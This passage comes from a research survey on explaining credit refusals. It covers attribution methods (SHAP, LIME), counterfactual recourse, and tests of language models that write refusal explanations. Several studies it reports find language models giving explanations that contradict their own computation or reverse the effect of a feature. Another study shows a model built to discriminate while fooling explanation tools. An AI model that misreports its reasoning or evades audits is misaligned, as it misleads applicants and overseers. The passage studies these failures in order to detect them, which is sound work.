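The invented model is enough to produce a conflict. Here, removing a feature means replacing it with its value in the profile with no problems, and the test for infidelity removes one feature at a time. The score then falls by 4 for history, 4 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The table compares three explanations of the same refusal, each listing the two features with the largest attributions. The attributions are in the order history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries.

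| Method | Attributions | Reasons listed | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference with no problems | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Effect of removing each feature alone | 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | History, utilization | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Shapley values, reference with a short history | 0, 4, 3, 2.5 | Utilization, delinquency | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

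Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The explanation that lists the effect of removing each feature has zero infidelity, because the infidelity test measures exactly those changes. Delinquency and inquiries do best on sufficiency because they add 5.5 points when there is no other problem. Utilization and delinquency do best on comprehensiveness because removing utilization also removes the whole joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues use a different model, with four features, to prove that the three measures can conflict. Raising the value of any feature never lowers that model's score, so the conflict does not come from erratic behavior in the model.

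They take the conflict as a sign that the word "faithful" is not fully defined. For example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness test the two readings, described earlier, of a bare list of features. They compare eight measures and find that the measures differ in which altered files they use, what counts as a good result for each file, and how the results are combined. They think the tester should choose a measure that suits how the explanation will be used, and justify the choice.

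Even ranking the reasons involves such a choice for a lender. Shanklin and colleagues show that picking the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values amounts to picking the notice that scores best on one measure of faithfulness. A lender could therefore truthfully report a perfect result on that measure even if a different notice scored better on another. An auditor needs to know which measure the lender used and why.

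### Tests on refused credit card applicants

In 2023, Blattner and colleagues compared commercial and open-source explanation tools on real credit files. At the time, they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending. They trained credit models on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017, then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies used their tools, and the researchers used four open-source set-ups, to identify the four features that did most to cause each refusal.

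Six of the nine sets of answers came from SHAP. The other three came from LIME, which makes many altered copies of an applicant's file, scores them with the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

One test found other applicants who closely matched each refused applicant on the four features. If those features drove the refusal, the model should refuse most of the matches. Another test altered the four features, mostly for the better, and counted how many of the refused applicants the model would then approve. The table gives average results for the more complex models.

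| How the tool chose the four features | Matches the model approved (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards refusal | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME was only slightly better than a random choice on these models. It did much better on a simpler logistic regression, where changing the four features it listed got 16% of applicants approved, compared with 9% for the same type of SHAP tool. This may be because a linear formula approximates a simple model more closely. Two of the SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their contribution regardless of direction, so they can list a feature that helped the applicant. On the complex models, these two did worse than the other SHAP tools, with 15% and 24% of matches approved.

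The test with matched applicants resembles a test of sufficiency, and the one with altered features resembles a test of comprehensiveness. The 4% does not show that the four features were enough to cause the refusals, because people who match on four credit features tend to be alike in many other ways. Altering those features got only about one applicant in eight approved. Blattner and colleagues point out that the complex models had hundreds of features, so four could change the score only a little, and that some applicants were far from the approval line.

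The researchers did not know the true reasons for the refusals, so they could only compare the tools with each other, with random choices and with closely correlated features. Their data provider also hid some feature descriptions, which kept them from testing how well lenders translate features into reason codes. This gap is serious because applicants see only the codes. A shorter overview of the project, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), concludes that some tools gave reliable information but none was best for every regulatory task.

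### When methods give different reasons

The tools that did well in these tests often chose the same features. Most of their remaining disagreements on complex models disappeared when Blattner and colleagues grouped related features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. However, all the best tools used a version of SHAP, so some agreement was to be expected.

Studies that compare a wider range of methods find more disagreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to models trained on several kinds of data, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. They measured how many of the most important features two methods had in common, and whether those features had the same rank and pushed the decision in the same direction. The methods often disagreed, generally more on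 the loan data than on a set of criminal justice records with seven features, and at least as much for a neural network as for a logistic regression.

The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. In a separate survey on resolving such conflicts, 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said the person did not know what to do.

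LIME and baseline Shapley values can give different reasons for the same score without either being wrong. A LIME weight describes how the score responds to changes near the applicant's file, while a baseline Shapley value divides up the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference profile, which may be very different from the applicant's. But if a lender can choose the method after seeing the results, it can send whichever list of reasons is easiest to defend. Fixing the method and the reference profile in advance would prevent this.

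### Making a biased model look harmless

A dishonest lender could go further and design a model to mislead the explanation tools. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with models that decided real cases solely by race or gender. LIME and SHAP have the model score artificial files, which often look unlike real ones, so a model can discriminate against real applicants and still appear harmless to these tools. On the German loan data, the model used only gender, yet Slack and colleagues report that neither tool flagged gender as important for any applicant tested.

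This took deliberate effort, and it isn't evidence that lenders do it. But it shows that a harmless-looking list of attributions doesn't prove a model is free of discrimination. A better check is to run pairs of realistic applications that differ only in gender or race, as researchers have done with language models, because the model then has to score both as it would real applications. Honest lenders face a milder form of this problem, since unreliable scores for unrealistic files can distort their attributions too.

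### Showing that a refusal was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods give little help to applicants who want to challenge a decision. By one of their standards, a refusal is correct if the true probability of repayment for someone with the applicant's features falls below the lender's own cut-off. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve a refused applicant's chances. This seems absurd and may well reveal a fault in the model. But it shows at most that the model's estimate is wrong for some file similar to the applicant's, so the refusal could still be correct.

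They prove similar limits for two other types of explanation. A counterfactual explanation might show that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. If the two deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. An anchor is a set of feature values that nearly always leads to the same decision in similar files. If an anchor leads to refusal even though those values seem good enough for a loan, the model must be wrong about someone similar, but not necessarily about this applicant. These limits hold even if the applicant's intuitions are right. Since most models make some mistakes, a conflict between an explanation and those intuitions is weak grounds for overturning a decision.

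Freiesleben and colleagues are even more doubtful about a variant called counterfactual Shapley values, because it relies heavily on the model's output for files far from the applicant's. The same objection seems to apply to baseline Shapley values when the reference profile is far from the applicant's.

Other evidence can justify reversing a denial. An applicant can prove that a value in the file is wrong and that the model approves the corrected file, or can present facts that were not among the model's inputs.

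An applicant could also challenge a refusal on the ground that equally good models disagree about it. A lender's model depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. By Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, the chance that the refusal was a mistake is at least about 30%, if the applicant's file is accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

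A list of principal reasons provides none of this evidence, although it may suggest which entries to check. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose that lenders tell applicants what data they used and how much equally good models disagree about the case. They also propose that lenders let applicants run the model on corrected values.

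## Telling applicants what would change the decision

A refused applicant can learn what to do next from a counterfactual explanation, whereas a list of principal reasons may show only what counted against them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The paper proposes that people should get such statements about any automated decision on request, to help them understand it, contest it or get a different one next time. The lender does not have to reveal how its model works, because the statement only describes an input that would have produced a different output.

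### Searching for the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program starts from the applicant's file and looks for the closest file that gets the desired score. Wachter and colleagues write this as a search for the altered file x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the applicant's file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, y′ is the desired score, and d is the distance between the two files. The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and the second penalizes large changes to the file. The program keeps raising λ, the weight on the first term, until the altered file's score is close enough to y′.

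The distance has to make pounds comparable with years. They suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value and the median. If it is £8,000 for income and two years for time in a job, a £4,000 raise and one more year in the job both count as 0.5. This measure also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

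The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search produces. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an unscaled distance, the search produced impossible values, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, it changed only the exam score and, for black students, their race. One explanation was that a student would have had an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

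A counterfactual explanation that changes the applicant's race is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual explanation describes only some of the model's dependencies.

### Changes a person can make

Nobody can follow advice to change race or become younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are actionable. They look for the set of changes a that

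minimizes cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) contains the changes that are possible for this person. Age cannot change, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The cost function measures how difficult a change is, for instance by how many percentiles the person would have to move.

For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the software either finds the easiest set of changes that would get an applicant approved or proves that none exists. In a test on data from 30,000 credit card customers, one person who was refused would have got credit if their latest payment had been $790 instead of nothing. A payment of $515 would also have been enough if they had had one more month of zero balance in the past six.

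Some people had no recourse under the most accurate version of this credit card model, but everyone had it under other versions that were almost as accurate. Ustun and colleagues traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults, so that people regain recourse over time.

Researchers now often combine the two ideas. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses a search much like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, but holds protected traits fixed so that the advice covers only financial behaviour.

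### The fix missing from the notice

In the invented credit model, the notice based on Shapley values lists the delinquency and the many inquiries. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 6, and the applicant scores 9.5. The table shows what the score would be if the applicant removed one problem.

| Problem removed | New score | Decision | Listed on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilization | 5.5 | Approve | No |
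| Short history | 5.5 | Approve | No |
| Delinquency | 6.5 | Refuse | Yes |
| Many inquiries | 7 | Refuse | Yes |

The notice reports the attributions accurately but omits the short credit history and the card balance, even though fixing either one would be enough to get the applicant approved. Paying down the balance is the more useful advice, because only time can lengthen a credit history. Removing both listed problems would also work, since the score would fall to 4, but the applicant cannot undo a payment they really missed.

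In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) listed the four features with the largest SHAP scores for each person refused by a logistic regression trained on public home equity credit applications. 77.3% of these lists had no single feature that the person could change to get approved. The figure was 46.8% for the same type of model on a larger public dataset of about 120,000 borrowers.

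SHAP's choice of features explains only part of the 77.3%. Of the people refused, 22.2% could not have got approval by any feasible change, and 36.8% needed to change at least two features together. The other 41.0% could have got approval with one change, and SHAP listed a suitable feature for just over half of them. Dropping features that nobody can change, such as age, before choosing the top four helped only a little.

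Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness instead. A feature's responsiveness is the share of feasible changes to it alone that would lead to approval. Suppose an applicant with three loans would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. They suggest withholding the explanation when no change would help. A US lender could not do this, because it must give its reasons for every refusal. It could, however, add the responsive features to the notice.

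The ordinary list is also worth keeping. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes between justifying a decision and advising the applicant. Advice about the easiest change could hide that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot control. In the invented model, an applicant told only about utilization might never check whether the delinquency was a mistake.

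### From a feature to an action

Barocas and colleagues object that an applicant's actions rarely change just one feature. An applicant who needs a higher income could ask for a raise, work more hours or change jobs. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and five points for each year in the current job, and requires a score of 60. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has three years in the job scores 55, so the smallest change that leads to approval might be an increase in income to $45,000. If the applicant takes a new job at $48,000, the years reset to zero and the score falls to 48. Staying in the current job for six more months and getting a $3,000 raise would bring the score to 60.5, enough for approval.

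The applicant may not know that time in the job matters, since the explanation mentions only income. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their own lists of changes have this problem. They suggest also telling applicants which other features must stay the same, or recommending changes large enough to leave a margin for error.

Changes can also affect each other even if the applicant keeps the same job. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least a fixed amount. Suppose the required margin is $1,000 a month and the applicant's is $500. An extra $500 of income would be enough if their spending stayed the same. If they spend half of every extra dollar, they need an extra $1,000, and if they spend all of it, no raise would be enough.

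Wachter and colleagues concede that such dependencies may make their explanations less useful as advice. They reply that an explanation can change several features together, such as income and career, and that it still helps people find errors in their files. The second reply is strong, because a clerk who mistypes an income doesn't change the applicant's spending. It is therefore reasonable to treat the features as independent when correcting a mistake.

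To advise applicants on real changes, a lender needs to know what causes what. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites the argument that counterfactual explanations show people where they need to get to but not how. A causal model could help, but Wachter and colleagues doubt that lenders could build accurate ones and explain them to the public.

Moving further in the recommended direction does not always help. One applicant in Cheon and colleagues' study was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again at 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month. With everything else unchanged, the model would have approved them only if they earned at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would reward a lower income. They may be right about lenders'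 models, since Cheon and colleagues used their own, but ordinary training does not prevent it. The one-direction requirement on predicted risk, discussed earlier, would prevent both problems.

### Who chooses the advice

There are usually many ways to turn a refusal into an approval, and the lender decides which ones to mention. The lender's choice of how to scale features such as income and time in a job can affect the advice. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equates a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another whose data equates it with $10,000. If an applicant needs either $7,000 more income or one more year in the job, the first lender's program will recommend waiting, because it treats the year as the smaller change, and the second's will recommend earning more. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes are for this applicant.

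The lender's interests may also influence which changes it suggests. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify at the rate that earns it the most. The applicant might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan. Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to choose the best advice. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because collecting that information to respect people's autonomy would invade their privacy.

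Wachter and colleagues propose giving applicants several varied explanations and letting them choose. Other researchers have proposed tools that let people try out changes themselves, and the consumer finance company Credit Karma already offers a credit score simulator. Barocas and colleagues consider these tools among the most promising approaches, but doubt that lenders will go far with them, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model. Wachter and colleagues think a reasonable limit on the number of explanations would protect trade secrets. The disagreement is partly about how many answers lenders can give without exposing the model, and Ustun and colleagues suggest calculating the minimum number someone would need to copy it.

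Barocas and colleagues also want the law to make lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest exploring a duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. The disclosure requirement would be easier to enforce. It would let a regulator see whether a lender consistently recommends the changes that suit the lender, though it would not make the advice good.

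### When the lender changes the model

An applicant may spend a year following a lender's advice and then find that the lender has a new model. Lenders retrain their models when the economy changes or when borrowers behave differently, possibly because they are following earlier explanations. Wachter and colleagues propose that a lender could keep using the old model for that applicant, or agree by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated changes within a set period.

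Such a promise moves the risk from the applicant to the lender. If a recession makes applicants with the same file more likely to default, the lender would have to approve a loan it now expects to lose money on. A short deadline would limit that risk, but it would rule out slow changes such as building up a longer credit history. Without a promise, a lender could at least recommend changes that would lead to approval under many models. *ElliCE* (2026) takes this approach with sets of models that fit the data about equally well.

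The applicant's circumstances can change too. Plečko and colleagues compare reapplying to retaking an exam. A student who failed may follow the advice to attend office hours, but their sleep and stress will also differ the second time, though their ability will be much the same. Plečko and colleagues argue that researchers should estimate the chance of success on the second attempt, preferably from records of the same people before and after a change. Lenders could collect such records from people who reapply. Barocas and colleagues also recommend studying which routes to approval have worked for earlier applicants.

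### A true reason that leaves people refused

Language models now explain decisions made by fixed rules, and their explanations can fail in a way that ordinary checks miss. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it under the federal rules. The language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the housing authority will turn it down because of the home.

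Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. A student who applies for one type of financial aid does not get recourse from advice to apply for another. Lending advice often fails this test. One of Ustun and colleagues' lists of suggested changes includes cutting the requested loan from $7,432 to $3,684.

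In this analysis, a reason is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, and contains no unnecessary facts. An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one fact from every reason. The two reasons for refusing the family, its assets and its home, have no fact in common, so an explanation that gives only one of them does not give recourse, even though it is true.

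In the invented credit model, by contrast, the smallest sets of facts sufficient for denial are history, utilization and delinquency, which add up to 7, and history, utilization and inquiries, which add up to 6.5. Utilization is in both sets, so an explanation that cites only utilization gives recourse. Citing only the delinquency isn't enough, because the second set would still lead to denial. The notice listing the delinquency and the inquiries also gives recourse, since it includes a fact from each set, but the applicant has to fix both to get the loan.

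Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Four control access to documents, code or computing resources, and the other three cover food assistance, student aid and public housing. The models explained decisions they had not made. In the main test, they received the rules, the request and the refusal, and explained the refusal in two to four sentences. The study scored 141,750 explanations in all, using a program that could work out exactly which changes would reverse each refusal.

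In six of the seven rule sets, no single reason would give recourse on its own in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons. The exception was the code repository rules, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role. On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. The frontier models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons to address.

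None of the rules come from lending, and the results apply more directly to a lender's fixed rules, such as refusing everyone with a bankruptcy on file, than to credit scores. A score adds up many features, so one problem is seldom enough for a refusal. An applicant with a bankruptcy and a low score is in the same position as the family with two bars to housing.

### Why checking for correctness is not enough

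A lender might check explanations by testing whether their reasons are true. Arunkumar V measured how well such checks detect explanations that give no recourse, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that does not, counting a tie as half. A perfect check gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. If a check gives an explanation one point for containing any true reason, and nearly all the explanations in both groups contain one, most pairs tie and the AUROC is close to 0.5.

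| Check | Refusals tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation give a reason the rules actually applied? | One reason (smaller open models) | 0.93 |
| Does the explanation give a reason the rules actually applied? | Several reasons (all 20 models) | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna's rating of whether the reasons are true | Several reasons | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna's rating of whether acting on them would work | Several reasons | 0.97 |

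The same check works well when there is one reason but is useless when there are several. A language model judge helps only if it is good enough and the lender asks it the right question. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender that can run its own decision program on the changed file doesn't need a judge.

### Asking for every reason

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal, helped all 14 open models that had given recourse less than 90% of the time. Their rates rose by 14 to 61 percentage points, with Gemma-3-12B going from 23% to 84%. Frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. Letting models reason before answering also helped. But the longer explanations usually included more irrelevant facts, and the smaller open models still gave recourse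 only 43% of the time when there were four or more reasons.

Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference for the three small models tested. Arunkumar V also applied the changes these models recommended and reran the rules. Only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval, although 25% to 34% had recourse validity. The gap arises because an explanation can cite the right facts but recommend the wrong values for them, or none. A lender can catch these failures before sending a letter by making exactly the recommended changes to the file and checking that its system approves the result.

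## Language models that write up credit decisions

A lender can use a language model in a refusal in three different arrangements, and mistakes enter the explanation at different points in each.

| What decides | What the language model has when it explains | Where mistakes can enter |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The file and its own decision | Between its computation and its words |
| A credit model | The file, the decision and the attributions | Between the credit model and the attributions, then between the attributions and the words |
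| A credit model | The file and the decision | In the language model's guess at which features mattered, then in its words |

In the invented credit model, the refused applicant has four problems, and the delinquency and the many inquiries have the largest attributions. A language model that is given this ranking only has to put it into words. It could still misstate it, for example by turning "many inquiries" into "many unpaid debts". Even accurate wording would leave out the high utilization, because the ranking does. A language model that is given only the file and the refusal has to pick two of the four problems without information about which two added the most points. There are six possible pairs, so a random choice would match the ranking one time in six.

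*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes two errors that can occur when a language model writes up the output of explanation tools. The language model can repeat a misleading correlation from a tool such as SHAP, or add a plausible but false cause. The paper argues that checking a claim about the credit model requires querying that model, since only its outputs can contradict the claim.

### When the language model scores the loan

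AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, studied language models that make the prediction themselves. They used about 396,000 repaid or defaulted loans that the US lender LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016. They trained LightGBM, a model made of decision trees, on 80% of the loans. They gave three small open language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) the same 21 features in a prompt, with no training on loans, and had them estimate the probability of repayment.

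LightGBM predicted best. Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan, it scored the repaid loan higher 73% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemma, 65% for Llama and 61% for Qwen.

The researchers then computed SHAP values for all four models, but for only 250 loans, because a language model has to score about 440 altered files to explain each one. The four models relied on many of the same features but weighted them differently. Loan length was the third most important feature for LightGBM but had almost no effect on the language models. A higher interest rate made LightGBM predict a higher chance of repayment, while it made all three language models predict a lower one. A refusal letter that cited a high interest rate would sound sensible for any of the four models, but it would match only the language models' predictions.

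To get self-explanations, the researchers asked each language model whether a feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the answers with the SHAP values for two features. The answers agreed with the SHAP values for the sub-grade, which is LendingClub's own rating of the loan. For the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, all three models answered that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its estimate of the likelihood of repayment.

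AlMarri and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a warning, but it does not prove that Gemma's explanation was unfaithful. Their question named a feature without describing any applicant, so Gemma's answer may have reflected general knowledge of lending. Each probability also came with a short explanation for that applicant. Those explanations would have been better to test, but the published comparison covers only the general answers.

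The SHAP values are uncertain too. For each loan, the researchers sampled four of the more than 50 billion billion orders in which 21 features can be switched. They filled in the missing features from five typical profiles, so Gemma may have responded to unrealistic mixed files instead of the debt ratio.

Agreement with SHAP would not prove much either. If a language model's explanations always list debt as a negative factor, they will match its SHAP values whenever its scores happen to follow common sense. A more direct check would be to raise the debt ratio in real files and rerun Gemma on them.

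### Copying a ranking and guessing one

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues tested language models that explain another model's decisions. They trained two credit models, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which uses decision trees), on LendingClub loans with 24 features. They then selected 500 applicants whose loans they had not used in training.

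In the first test, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the 24 feature names in order of their attributions and had to return them in the same order. They made one mistake in 3,000 lists, when Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". The task was only to copy a list of names, so the models did not have to write a sentence, give a value or indicate whether a feature had helped or hurt the applicant.

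In the second test, the language models received the applicant's details and the predicted probability of default, but not the ranking, and had to name the four features that mattered most. The table shows the average share of these four that were also in the credit model's top four.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
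|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would give 17% on average, so without examples the language models did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. For the logistic regression, 381 of Claude's 500 lists contained none of the right features. The way Geng and colleagues ranked the features may partly explain this. They multiplied each coefficient by the applicant's value, which amounts to comparing the applicant with a reference profile whose encoded features are all zero. A different reference profile could have produced a ranking closer to the language models' lists.

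The two examples were the applicants with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data, along with their correct top features. The examples helped more with the logistic regression, where a feature has the same weight for everyone, than with XGBoost, where a feature's effect can depend on the rest of the applicant's file. Even with examples, GPT-4-turbo named all four features correctly for only 13 of the 500 applicants with the logistic regression and 3 with XGBoost.

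The file doesn't contain the weights that a particular lender's model uses, and general knowledge can't supply them, though newer language models might guess better because they know more about lending. Arunkumar V found a similar problem with decisions made by fixed rules. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of its explanations when it had the rules and 58% when it didn't. For public housing, the share fell from 100% to 15% without the rules. Three much smaller models averaged 95% when the prompt listed every reason for the refusal.

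### From attributions to sentences

A letter has to do more than list features in order. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations for people a model had turned down. These people included 100 applicants from the German loan data mentioned earlier, which date from the 1970s. The prompt contained the three largest SHAP values, the applicant's details and typical values for approved applicants. Another language model then extracted the claims from each explanation so the researchers could compare them with the prompt. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

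The table gives the share of claims about the loan applicants that were correct.

| Language model | Value of the feature | Whether it helped or hurt | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The weaker models usually copied the values correctly but often got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, even though the prompt gave it. Across all four datasets, 86% of these errors presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for rejecting them. For example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour in this credit model, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed its explanation might open an account and get a worse score.

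*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a more serious failure. The paper's credit model predicted a 94% chance that an applicant with an income of $92,000 would default on a $92,000 loan for a business venture. The size of the loan had by far the largest attribution, but the explanation written by Phi-2, an old language model with 2.7 billion parameters, left it out. The explanation instead gave the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as reasons for the high risk, although all three had lowered the predicted risk according to the attributions.

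This single case does not show how often such failures happen. Pratama and Tseng suggest that what phi-2 had learned about credit in general overrode the numbers in the prompt. That could explain why it cited the business venture as a risk, but it is a weaker explanation for the high income, which few people believe makes a borrower riskier. The pattern that Van den Bulck and colleagues found fits better, because phi-2 may have treated whatever was in a high-risk file as a reason for the risk.

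In the same study, one error arose before the language model wrote anything. A record of past default ranked 16th of 17 features in the attributions because the credit model relied on the loan's grade, which reflected past defaults. A letter that followed the attributions exactly would mention the grade but not the past default it reflected.

Software can catch many of the errors in wording. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. It would have caught phi-2's reversed directions, but it could not detect the missing default because the letter and the table would agree.

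### Whether the applicant's group changes the explanation

Van den Bulck and colleagues also tested whether explanations differ between social groups. Their credit model did not use sex, age or foreign worker status, but a language model may see these details in the file. They generated explanations with the details included, removed, or with one changed, such as a woman relabelled as a man. In the last two cases the attributions and the rest of the file stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the explanations must come from the language model.

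Changing the label had little effect on accuracy but sometimes changed the tone. The researchers scored tone from −1 to 1 by counting positive and negative words. On the loan data, changing the label significantly affected the tone of only one language model, GPT-4o mini. When older applicants' ages were changed to 25 in their files, its average score fell from 0.04 to −0.03. The shift is small and barely statistically significant, and an applicant would be unlikely to notice it in a single letter.

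The effects were larger outside lending. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections to law school applicants, it added a disclaimer, such as a statement that race and gender had played no part, for 38% of non-white applicants, but for only 10% when the researchers relabelled the same people as white. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so a disclaimer left less room for everything else. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not.

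Some group differences would remain even if the language model never saw these details. On the loan data, GPT-4o mini correctly identified the most important feature for 90% of men but only 65% of women, so women would get the wrong main reason more often. It tended to put the checking account first whatever the attributions were, which was right for 57% of men and 38% of women. The men and women were different applicants with different attributions, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o mini would treat a woman differently from a man with the same file.

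Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences on any of the four datasets when the researchers removed the protected details. With only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences. A lender that uses a cheaper model, perhaps to keep applicants' data on its own computers, cannot assume the same result.

### What lenders do in practice

Lenders have disclosed little about whether they use language models to write reasons for refusal. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks are letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. These memos help bankers decide on a loan, so their use doesn't show that AI writes the letters to refused applicants. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft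 in which 76% of banks expected autonomous AI decisions. That figure measures expectations about AI in general, and SAS and Microsoft sell AI software to banks.

Researchers have proposed or built systems for two of the arrangements. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, propose using attribution methods to keep an explanation true to the model and a language model to make it readable. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) trains a language model to make decisions and explain them, and applies it to mortgage approvals. One reason to let the language model decide is that attribution methods usually need a table of clearly defined features, which a lender doesn't have when the evidence is in letters and other free text.

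Xylitytech's *Generative AI for Lending* advertises software that drafts adverse action notices. It warns that notices written by general-purpose AI tools give reason codes that don't match those from the lender's underwriting system. This is marketing and names no lender, but the experiments give reason to expect such a mismatch when a language model hasn't received the credit model's reasons.

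## Building systems whose explanations match their computation

The tests described so far detect unfaithful explanations in existing systems, but developers can also try to prevent them. A lender can use a credit model simple enough for people to read. Nobody can read a language model this way, so researchers have tried training language models to explain themselves faithfully, or checking the models' explanations against their internal activity.

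### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organizations should make serious decisions with interpretable models instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated to understand.

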